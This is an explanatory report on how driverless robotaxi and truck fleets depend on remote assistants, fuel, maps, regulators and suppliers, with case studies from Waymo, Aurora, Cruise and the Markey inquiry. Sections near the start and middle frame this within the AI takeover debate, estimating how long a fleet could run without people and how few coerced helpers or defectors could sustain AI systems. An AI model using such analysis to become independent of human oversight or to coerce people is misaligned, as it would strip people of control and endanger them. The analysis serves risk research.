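# Could driverless fleets run without the people who support them?

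## What driverless fleets are and why their need for people matters

A driverless fleet is a group of robotaxis or trucks that one operator runs on public roads with nobody on board to take over. A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hail through an app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, runs driverless freight trucks on highways between cities in Texas and Arizona.

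Engineers call the sensors, computers and software that do the driving an automated driving system. (Waymo and Aurora call theirs the Waymo Driver and the Aurora Driver.) The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Many ordinary cars now have Level 2 systems, which can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car in front while the person in the driver's seat watches the road. J3016 does not count these as automated driving systems. The term starts at Level 3, where the system does all the driving but a person must be ready to take over on request. Driverless fleets use Level 4 systems, which do all the driving and also handle their own failures, but only within limits that their developer has set. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but no company operates one.

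The limits reflect what the technology can do. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to expect current systems to handle every traffic situation a human driver handles. The group, German researchers from universities, industry and the federal highway institute, treats remote human help as the way to run a driverless service in the meantime.

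### One second of driving

A robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour on a city street covers about 13 metres in a second. In that second, its computers repeat the same cycle many times. Shi and colleagues divide this cycle into three blocks: sense, plan and act.

Sensing starts with raw data from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software uses this data to work out the car's position and heading, typically by matching the data against a stored map, since ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres and a traffic lane is only three or four metres wide. It also groups the data into objects, labels them (van, cyclist, traffic cone) and extracts further features of each. The result is a simplified model of the street. A prediction module then uses other road users' movements to estimate where each will be a moment later. For example,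 a parked van will probably stay where it is, and a cyclist coming up behind it will probably swing out around it.

The car then plans in steps, from coarse to fine. A behaviour module picks one of a set of predefined actions, in this case waiting behind the van or overtaking it. If it picks overtaking, a path module finds a collision-free path past the van, and a trajectory module sets the speed along that path. Finally, in the act block, a control module turns the planned trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes and corrects small errors as the car moves. New sensor data has arrived by then, so if the cyclist has braked instead of swinging out, the next cycle produces a different plan.

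All of these steps run on computers inside the vehicle, and probably have to. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels two metres in 150 milliseconds, and the reply still has to travel back. That delay is acceptable when a person is advising a stationary car, but it would make a braking system slower to respond.

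Some of what the cycle needs comes from outside the car. A customer picks the destination, the operator's dispatch software assigns the car, and the map exists before the trip begins. But once the car has its route and map, it can get around the van without a data link. The designers decide separately whether it should keep driving for long without one. Shi and colleagues list a safe and comfortable stop when the connection drops as one of the vehicle's functions in a remotely supported service.

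### The limits of the system and the help it gets

The operational design domain is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system. A truck whose domain excludes fog, for example, has to wait at the terminal until the fog clears. Aurora (2026) told investors in February that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in the previous year. It also announced software that it had validated for rain, fog and heavy wind, so a software release can expand a domain without any change to the road.

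A domain is also different from the area where the law lets a vehicle drive. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban followed two incidents, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). In one, three cars drove into a construction zone. In the other, shown in a widely shared video, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it sold them, including those outside California, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo had evidently judged its system fit for freeways, and the department disagreed about freeways with roadworks. A domain is therefore best read as the developer's claim about its own product, which can be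 wrong for conditions near the domain's limits.

When a vehicle reaches such an edge in the middle of a trip, a person elsewhere may step in through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the person gives advice when the vehicle requests it, and the vehicle keeps doing the driving. For example, if a car stops because its software has classed a shadow on the road as an obstacle, the remote assistant looks at the camera picture and replies that the way is clear. The car's own system then plans and drives the next stretch. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data link. Someone at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals might, for example, back a stuck car out of a blocked alley.

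Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the person's input enters the vehicle's cycle. Input to the sense or plan block is assistance. A remote assistant might help with sensing by identifying an object or interpreting a police officer's hand signal, or help with planning by approving an overtaking manoeuvre that the system has proposed. Input that goes straight to the controllers or to the steering and brakes is remote driving. They argue that the equipment at the desk cannot distinguish the two, since even a steering wheel can be a tool for assistance. The person could steer around the shadow or straight over it, and the vehicle's software could process that movement as an answer to whether the shadow is a real obstacle, without turning the vehicle's wheels.

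Waymo says its service uses human assistance but does not rely on remote drivers. According to the company, staff do not watch the cars continuously but respond to specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice.

The distinction is less clear when the advice takes a vehicle outside its domain. If an assistant marks an area as drivable where the system had detected an object, the system may then ignore that object, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues say that in this case the person must monitor the vehicle continuously. The system still steers, but the person does some of the watching that a driver would do. Some researchers also distinguish a third kind of help, remote intervention, in which a distant person releases a vehicle to start or continue its trip, orders it to stop safely or switches the system off. This takes very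 little work, but a vehicle that needs the release will not move without it.

If no help comes, or if something on the vehicle breaks, the system should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi with a failed lidar might pull over to the kerb, stop and switch on its hazard lights. A truck on a highway would normally stop on the shoulder. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles around it, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. By late October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking safety, had granted an exemption that allows warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. An association of independent truckers and several safety groups had opposed it. Stopping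 makes the vehicle safer for the moment, but it stays where it is until the system can resume or a person restarts it, repairs it or tows it away.

The last term is the high-definition map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs, signals and kerbs that the vehicle compares with what its sensors detect. The map gives a car the position of the stop line at a junction even when a bus is standing on it. Making these maps used to take a lot of human work, and Aurora says it has eliminated most of it. According to the company, a person drives a new route once by hand, and algorithms on its servers then label the features of the road with "little to no human assistance". Aurora was describing its own product to shareholders, and its claim covers making a new map, not what happens when the road later changes.

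### How large the fleets are

At the end of 2026, driverless taxis are a substantial business in a number of American cities, while driverless trucking has barely started. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, up from 3,000 in February (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 American cities (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*), and earlier in the year it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week (TechCrunch, cited in UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In California, the state regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September and 33.3 million miles over the third quarter, with no rider aboard for nearly half of those miles (analysed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Aurora told shareholders in late October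 that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, a small number compared with the millions of heavy trucks on American roads. These figures leave out Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators, so they are not world totals.

### Why their need for people matters

Driverless fleets have come up in the debate about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems seize control from people against their will. Some people argue that even an AI hostile to people would need them to deliver new chips for its computers and fuel for power stations, and to repair whatever broke. An AI in that position would have a practical reason to keep people alive and willing to work, at least until it became what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, able to maintain and expand itself without human labour.

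People keep driverless fleets running, even though the growth of these fleets looks like a sign that the need for people is ending. Aurora has validated its trucks to carry goods the roughly 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix with nobody in the cab. Some of the people who support driverless fleets advise the vehicles from a distance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "a small army of human overseers". Early in 2026, Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any one time for its 3,000 cars. Many more people who have never worked for Waymo or Aurora repair the roads and traffic signals, keep the power and phone networks on, and make the spare parts.

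## Kinds of dependence on people

Any useful definition of dependence has to include time, because if all of these people stopped work on the same day, the effects would arrive at very different times. A robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant's advice would be stuck immediately. Closing a tyre factory would probably make no difference to the same car for months, because the car already has tyres and the depot has spares.

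A fleet depends on a support system if, without that system, the fleet's useful work would stop or fall below a stated level within a stated time. For example, if a company needs its trucks to deliver at least half their usual tonnage, the fleet depends on a supply of new tyres over a year but not over a week.

In *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies*, Petit and Phillips of the US government's Argonne National Laboratory take a similar approach to any facility that a region relies on. They ask how long the facility can go without a resource before the impact is severe, what share of its operations it can maintain with and without a backup, and whether any rule would force it to shut down. They combine the answers into a dependency curve. For a factory whose backup generator can power half its production, the curve would drop to 50% when the mains failed and to zero when the generator ran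 out of fuel.

### Four kinds of support

Remote advice and the data link that carries it are live help, which has to arrive while the vehicle is working. Losing the advice need not stop the whole fleet at once, since a car that meets no problem can keep driving. Suppose, for illustration, that each car meets a situation it can't handle without advice on average once every 20 hours of driving, at random times. Half the cars would be stuck after about 14 hours of driving, and fewer than one in ten would still be moving after 48 hours.

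Fuel and tyres are stocks, so work carries on as normal until they run out and then stops. The time to failure is the amount in store divided by daily use, so an operator who parks half the trucks makes the fuel last about twice as long.

Roads, maps and the vehicles themselves decay. A map becomes inaccurate one junction at a time, so the fleet loses its routes gradually. The stated level of service matters most for this kind of dependence, because a fleet that must serve 95% of its routes will fail long before one that must serve only half of them.

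All of these depend on the industry that makes replacements, including the mines and factories that supply tyres, sensors and new vehicles. Its loss takes the longest to have an effect, but once it is gone, stocks can't be replenished. Cotra makes a similar distinction between upkeep and production in her January 2026 post setting out the idea of self-sufficient AI. AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their equipment just to avoid powering down. To multiply, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. A fleet doesn't have to multiply, but its vehicles wear out, so it will eventually need a replacement industry.

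### Needs of the machine, of the law and of the budget

A truck without a permit can still move, unlike one without fuel, but its operator keeps it parked. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, would call the need for a permit a logical dependency, which works through human decisions and not through physical supplies, data or a shared location. They list laws, public policy and markets among the elements. For example, California's freeway ban took Waymo's cars off the freeways without changing the cars.

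One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the vehicle could still do the work if the rule disappeared. Petit and Phillips give the example of a fire code that requires people to evacuate a building when its water supply fails, even though the machines inside might run well without water. Similarly, a stopped driverless truck needed a person to set out warning triangles only until the regulator accepted beacons on the cab.

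It is less clear whether a vehicle needs a person to restart it after it has brought itself to a minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines this problem for privately owned cars. ISO 23793-1, an international standard, always requires some human interaction before a stopped vehicle resumes. The European Union's regulation accepts the driving system's own checks, a human operator's confirmation or both, so the same car could restart without a person.

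But some of the need is technical. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from flash ice and fog banks to a failed power supply and passengers who interfere with the driving. They think a better system could check its own condition and largely plan its own return to traffic. They also think some uncertainty will probably always remain, and that early automated cars need outside help, some of it at the roadside.

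Companies may also depend on people because they cost less than machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI could do without people. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and robots, expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. One of his examples is unloading a self-driving truck. A company may hire a person for this only because a machine would cost more, so the presence of a human loader doesn't prove that the job needs one. But if all the loaders left, the truck would stay full until somebody built the machine. Unlike a legal need, which can vanish along with the people who enforce it, a need that exists to save money becomes a physical one when the people leave, at least for a while.

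### What losing people's cooperation could mean

"Once people are gone" can describe several situations. Everyone might be dead, which is the case Cotra uses to test whether AI systems are self-sufficient. People might be alive but refuse to work for the fleet. They might resist it, for example by blocking roads or sabotaging equipment. Or a small group might keep helping, by choice or under duress, after everyone else has stopped.

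Whether a driverless fleet needs people to repair traffic signals depends partly on whether people still use the roads. If everyone were dead, nobody would repair a failed signal, but there would be no human traffic either. Signals exist mainly because people at a junction have no other way to agree on who goes first. A single operator's trucks could coordinate by radio instead, and might then need no signals. The operator would first have to change the software, because a truck that stops at dark signals would stop even at an empty junction.

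If people refused to repair traffic signals but kept driving, the signals would fail at about the same rate as before and stay broken. The fleet would still need them, because the junctions would still be full of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

Resistance could disable traffic signals much sooner. On 21 August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers broke into the city's signal control system. Olivarez-Giles (2008) reported in *Traffic engineers admit hacking* that they admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes, and that the signals took four days to recover fully. Automotive Fleet (2009), a trade magazine, quotes a later Los Angeles Times story in which the engineers instead set extremely long red lights on the most congested approaches. On either account, two people with inside knowledge disrupted the signals for days, even though the city had tried to block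 access beforehand and wanted the signals working again. The engineers chose major junctions, whereas random faults would also have affected quiet ones. The normal lifetime of the equipment is therefore a poor guide to how long a fleet would last if people were resisting.

A few helpers could make a big difference if the fleet needed only a few signals. Two technicians with a van of spare parts might look after, say, 40 junctions on one freight route, though not all those in a large city. If they were forced to do this work, they would also have the kind of access that the Los Angeles engineers had.

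Estimates of how many people an AI would need are guesses. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and wants someone to map the work and track the number. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or willing defectors would become very important in takeover scenarios. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining tasks are so scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. Similarly, a technician in Los Angeles can't replace a burnt-out signal controller in Phoenix.

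*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model that assumes people's capacity to restore AI systems after a shock may grow, but never shrinks, as the human population grows. An AI population that depends entirely on people for restoration therefore can't eliminate them without endangering itself, but one that can restore itself doesn't face this limit. This result is close to what the model assumes, and it doesn't show how many people are needed for any real support service, such as signals.

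### How long the whole fleet lasts

Suppose that a fleet requires every one of its supports, and write T₁ for the time to failure of the first, T₂ for the second, and so on up to Tₙ. The fleet lasts as long as the shortest of these times:

T(fleet) = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Engineers call this arrangement a series system. TU Delft's *System Reliability* gives the example of a chain, which breaks if any link does. The table applies the formula to five supports. All the times are invented, and real ones could be very different.

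| Support | Kind | Time to failure | With advice software added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote advice | Live help | 2 days | 400 days |
| Fuel at the depot | Stock | 14 days | 14 days |
| Tyres | Stock | 90 days | 90 days |
| Map | Decaying asset | 200 days | 200 days |
| New vehicles | Replacement industry | 1,500 days | 1,500 days |
| Whole fleet | | 2 days | 14 days |

With no substitutes, the fleet stops after two days because too many vehicles are stranded without advice. In the last column, the operator has added software that can answer the vehicles' questions for 400 days without maintenance. Advice now lasts 200 times as long, but the fleet lasts only seven times as long because it runs out of fuel on day 14. Having ten times as many tyres would not keep it running longer, since the fuel would still run out that day.

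The software and the human advisers form what engineers call a parallel system. Either one is enough, so support lasts until both have failed. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, also describes a standby model, in which the substitute stays off until the original fails. Their lifetimes then add up, so a 14-day fuel tank and a 10-day reserve tank last 24 days.

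A substitute is less useful if it relies on the same things as the original or the other supports. Petit and Phillips point out that emergency plans within a region tend to be similar, usually involving a backup generator with three or four days of fuel and an agreement for priority refuelling. Each plan may work by itself, but the region may not have enough fuel for all of them at once. Likewise, if the advice software runs on a server powered by the depot's fuel, the software will stop on day 14 too.

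The formula also treats the times as known. If they are random, the fleet's average life will be shorter than the shortest average time for any one support, because any of the supports might fail early. Course notes from Auburn University give the average life of a system as one divided by the sum of the failure rates, if its supports fail independently and at constant rates. If the times in the table are such averages, the fleet lasts an average of 1.7 days instead of 2, or about 11 days instead of 14 with the software. Constant rates describe sudden faults better than they describe a fuel tank, which empties fairly predictably.

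Partial losses can also combine to bring a fleet below the stated level, even if none would do so alone. For example, if the stated level is 50% of normal work, an outdated map might cut the fleet's work by 30% and a shortage of tyres might cut the remainder by 30%, leaving 49%.

### A Mars rover and an ordinary truck

NASA's Perseverance rover drives on Mars without roads, traffic signals or a repair shop, but it still depends on people. Mars is too far away for anyone to steer a rover by hand, so for 28 years, over several missions, human planners have studied the terrain and marked out routes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They usually place the waypoints no more than 100 metres apart and send the rover a plan to carry out. These plans are more like a stock of supplies than live help, because the rover can drive only as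 far as its last plan takes it.

Every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands because the Sun's hot gas could corrupt them. During the two-week pause in November 2023, the rovers stayed parked but kept monitoring the weather and radiation, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023). The mission teams had spent months preparing to-do lists for the spacecraft. Another pause ran from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*. NASA (2025) reported that the Curiosity rover's team could include very few activities in its last plan before that pause because of constraints meant to keep the rover safe. The rovers' time to failure without new commands in 2023 was therefore zero if their useful work is driving, but at least two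 weeks if it is monitoring the weather. The zero may partly reflect caution, since a parked rover is safer than a moving one when nobody can correct it.

In December 2025, JPL also tried using Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, in place of the route planners. Claude used images and slope data from orbit to set the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers still ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands.

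A truck with a human driver has most of the same dependencies as a driverless one. Both need fuel, tyres, roads, signals, people to load them and factories to build their replacements. The main difference is that the human-driven truck's live help, the driver, sits in the cab.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the drivers of a human-driven fleet stay at work while everyone else leaves. Their trucks run out of fuel after 14 days, as do the driverless trucks with the advice software. If the drivers leave too, their trucks stop immediately, and the driverless fleet runs two weeks longer. A driverless fleet therefore has one fewer person per truck who could refuse to work, but it still needs the people who supply the fuel and make the tyres. It may also need more help at the terminal, because it has no drivers who could fill the tanks and check the tyres.

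## Remote assistance

In the invented example, the fleet ran out of remote advice first, after two days. How long a real fleet would last without advice depends on how often its vehicles get stuck, and seven American operators have refused to say how often their staff step in. The companies did describe the procedure in early 2026, in letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts.

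### One request from start to finish

A robotaxi may need remote assistance when it reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a case like this to explain the process. According to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Aurora's trucks request help with similar problems, such as an unusual road closure.

Waymo's cars may request help even when they could confidently continue alone, according to the company's letter to Markey. Waymo's system sends the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it solves it before the agent replies.

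If it doesn't, the agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. In this example, the agent has to work out which lane the cones close. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car proposes a plan first, and the agent approves it or suggests a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area.

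Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds". The agent must spend most of that time looking and thinking, since the signal takes a fraction of a second.

The car then checks the agent's answer against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride through. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes a way back into the lane, and the car takes it.

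If the vehicle gets no answer, it should make itself safe. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. Waymo's and Motional's cars also look for a safe place to stop if they lose the connection. If the agent can't solve the problem remotely, Motional may send somebody to the car, and Waymo has roadside staff who can drive the car away.

Some of the work has little to do with driving. Waymo's agents check whether a cabin is clean or occupied, and its most experienced staff, the Event Response Team, deal with police, collisions and towing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo car during an emergency in Austin. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. With Waymo's staff guiding him, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

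### What the companies told Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In the letter to Waymo, he asked how often vehicles started a remote session, per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also asked where the remote staff worked, whether they could drive the vehicles, how long signals took to arrive, and how the company trained its staff and kept them sober.

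All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles use remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the rate a trade secret. Aurora said only that it varies. May Mobility argued that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair worry, but a company could publish its definition along with its number. Markey released the findings on 31 March and announced that he was working on a bill with "robust reporting requirements" and had asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

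The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote staff. In the table, a dash means Markey's office published no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | – |
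| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers the longer delays dangerous and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving unsafe. But it acknowledges that no research has found the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, and a stationary car can wait half a second for advice.

Tesla is the exception because its staff can drive the cars remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort that avoids waiting for a first responder or an employee to come and move the car. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

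Remote operators have crashed cars even at low speeds. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a Tesla up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

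### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars can show

Some press reports presented Waymo's 70 on-duty agents as its whole remote workforce. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, for example, reports that Waymo confirmed "that it has 70 remote assistants who monitor 3,000 vehicles". Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, without allowing for holidays or training. Waymo also says that the agents do not monitor the cars.

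The ratio is about one agent for every 43 cars, so a person can't be watching each car. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the ratio as a clue to how often the cars call for help, but it is a weak clue because the same ratio fits very different request rates. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer about one request every three miles. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would be answering about one every 28 miles.

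The ratio does limit how much help the cars can get. If they average 20 mph, four million miles is 200,000 hours of driving, and an agent could be helping for at most about 6% of that time. The ratio also depends on how many people a company chooses or is required to employ. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

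Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that a car started a remote session every four to five miles, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars were getting help 2–4% of the time. He added that they often requested help before it was certain they needed it, that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked, and that many others were quick confirmations. The session rate therefore doesn't show how often a car would have been stuck without help.

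Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, so Waymo had less than half as many assistants per vehicle in 2026. This suggests Waymo's cars need less human time, but Cruise's 2–4% would also fit under Waymo's 6% limit. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially over the years, but gives no number. Markey's letter also cites a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he intervened around 30 times a day. We can't calculate a rate per car from this without knowing how many cars he covered.

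### Wrong advice about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

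Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether the video was out of date. Neither seems likely to have been the main problem, because the agent was in Michigan, where latency is fairly low, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed.

A better explanation may be that the car had no good way to check this answer. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist on it. In this case, though, the road ahead was clear, and the car had requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence. The car's checks are much better suited to catching advice that would cause a collision than a wrong answer about the signals.

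Without the agent, the car might have stayed where it was until the bus left, which would have been legal and safe. But the agent isn't responsible for all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after earlier incidents, and another of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incident when it published its preliminary account. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Koopman estimates that the final report could come one to two years after the investigation opened.

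### Safe without advice, but perhaps not moving

The companies and their critics draw opposite conclusions from the same design. Aurora says its trucks operate safely without remote assistance because they pull over if they get no answer. Markey's office points out that a vehicle waiting at the roadside for its connection to return has stopped operating, so it relies on the people at the other end. Both can be right, since a truck stopped on the shoulder may be safe but can't deliver its freight while it waits.

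J3016, the industry's own standard, defines remote assistance as advice that helps a vehicle continue its trip when its driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further and argues that a person who supplies even one necessary input may count as a driver. That classification could matter a lot for licensing and liability, but the car is stuck without the input either way.

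The safety claim also has a gap. Suppose the connection fails while a remote operator is guiding a vehicle through roadworks outside its operational design domain. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator can no longer help, and that the driving system may be unable to stop the vehicle properly because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose allowing remote help only where the vehicle could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. A vehicle still waiting for its first answer when the link failed would be in a much better position.

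How long a fleet could run without its remote staff depends largely on the share of requests that would leave a vehicle stuck if nobody answered. If cars sent a request every 4.5 miles, as Cruise's did, and one request in 100 left the car stuck, a car would get stuck every 450 miles on average. Waymo's cars were each covering about 190 miles a day in February 2026, so at that pace half of them would be stuck within two days. If the share were one in 1,000, it would take about 16 days. Both shares are guesses, and the calculation assumes that stuck cars stay stuck. Some would get going again, for example when a delivery van moved out of the way, while others would block the cars behind them.

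An operator might also stop the service before the cars got stuck. Zoox says it reduces the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. Waymo has four assistance centres, two of them in the Philippines, and moves work to the others if one fails. This protects well against a fire in one building, but it helps less when demand surges everywhere at once, as in San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, and not at all if the staff at all four centres refuse to work.

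### Could an AI give the advice?

Software has already taken over some of the work. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits in its letter to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Motional doesn't give the total number of interactions, so we can't tell how far it fell. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by almost 90%. But if Motional's cars began needing help with many new things, it could have fallen much less.

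Motional also says that the plans its agents review can become training data, which should reduce the need for help later. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, likewise expect driving systems to learn to handle more of the temporary changes, such as roadworks and accident scenes, that often defeat them now. (Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.)

Another approach would be to replace the human agent with an AI model and leave the car as it is. Many of the questions agents answer look suitable for a model. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is a question about a picture, and the model would have seconds to answer it, far longer than the car's software has for each driving decision. Proposing a path is harder, though Claude did a similar task in JPL's Mars rover test, where it set the waypoints with much more time and human checking.

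The main technical worry is that the model might make the same mistakes as the car. Human agents are useful partly because people and software tend to make different mistakes. If the developer trained the model on the same data as the car, it might be wrong about the same buses that had confused the car. A fair test would therefore use the requests that the cars send. A high score on ordinary street scenes would be weak evidence that the model could help, since the cars already handle most of those alone.

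As with unloading trucks, the fact that people still do this job is weak evidence that it needs them. Companies may not have had much reason to automate it. Vogt said in 2023 that Cruise already needed so little help that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", according to Gizmodo. The same may be true of Waymo, which has 70 agents on duty for 400,000 rides a week, or less than two minutes of paid time per ride.

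Some observers expect a lasting human role. Koopman says people will have a part in the vehicles' behaviour "for the foreseeable future", because AI systems can't predict every situation on the road. An employee of a company that sells remote assistance guesses that the cars will always need human judgement, according to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a report in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The employee has an obvious interest in that answer. Koopman's point is stronger, but it shows only that some situations will confuse the car, not that a person would always handle them better than a second AI system with more time to analyse them.

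The advice therefore looks like one of the easier kinds of support to automate, at least for a fleet that can tolerate some stuck vehicles. Roadside work is harder to automate. An AI could talk a police officer through switching off the driving system, but the officer still has to get in and drive. A car with a broken wheel needs a tow truck, and tow trucks still have human drivers.

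## Power cuts, dark traffic signals and lost cellular service

About 70 people can remotely support thousands of cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a large number of Waymo's cars to send requests for help on the same evening, and many of them stopped in the street. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, then sent the company a list of questions. Waymo's (2026) reply, filed on 30 January, gives the most detailed timeline of what happened.

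### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), said the outage began at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo says it detected the first dark traffic signals earlier, at about noon.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns crossing. At some dark signals, though, the car requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for an answer before crossing. According to the filing, this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. The company began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 PM only because its own buildings had lost power.

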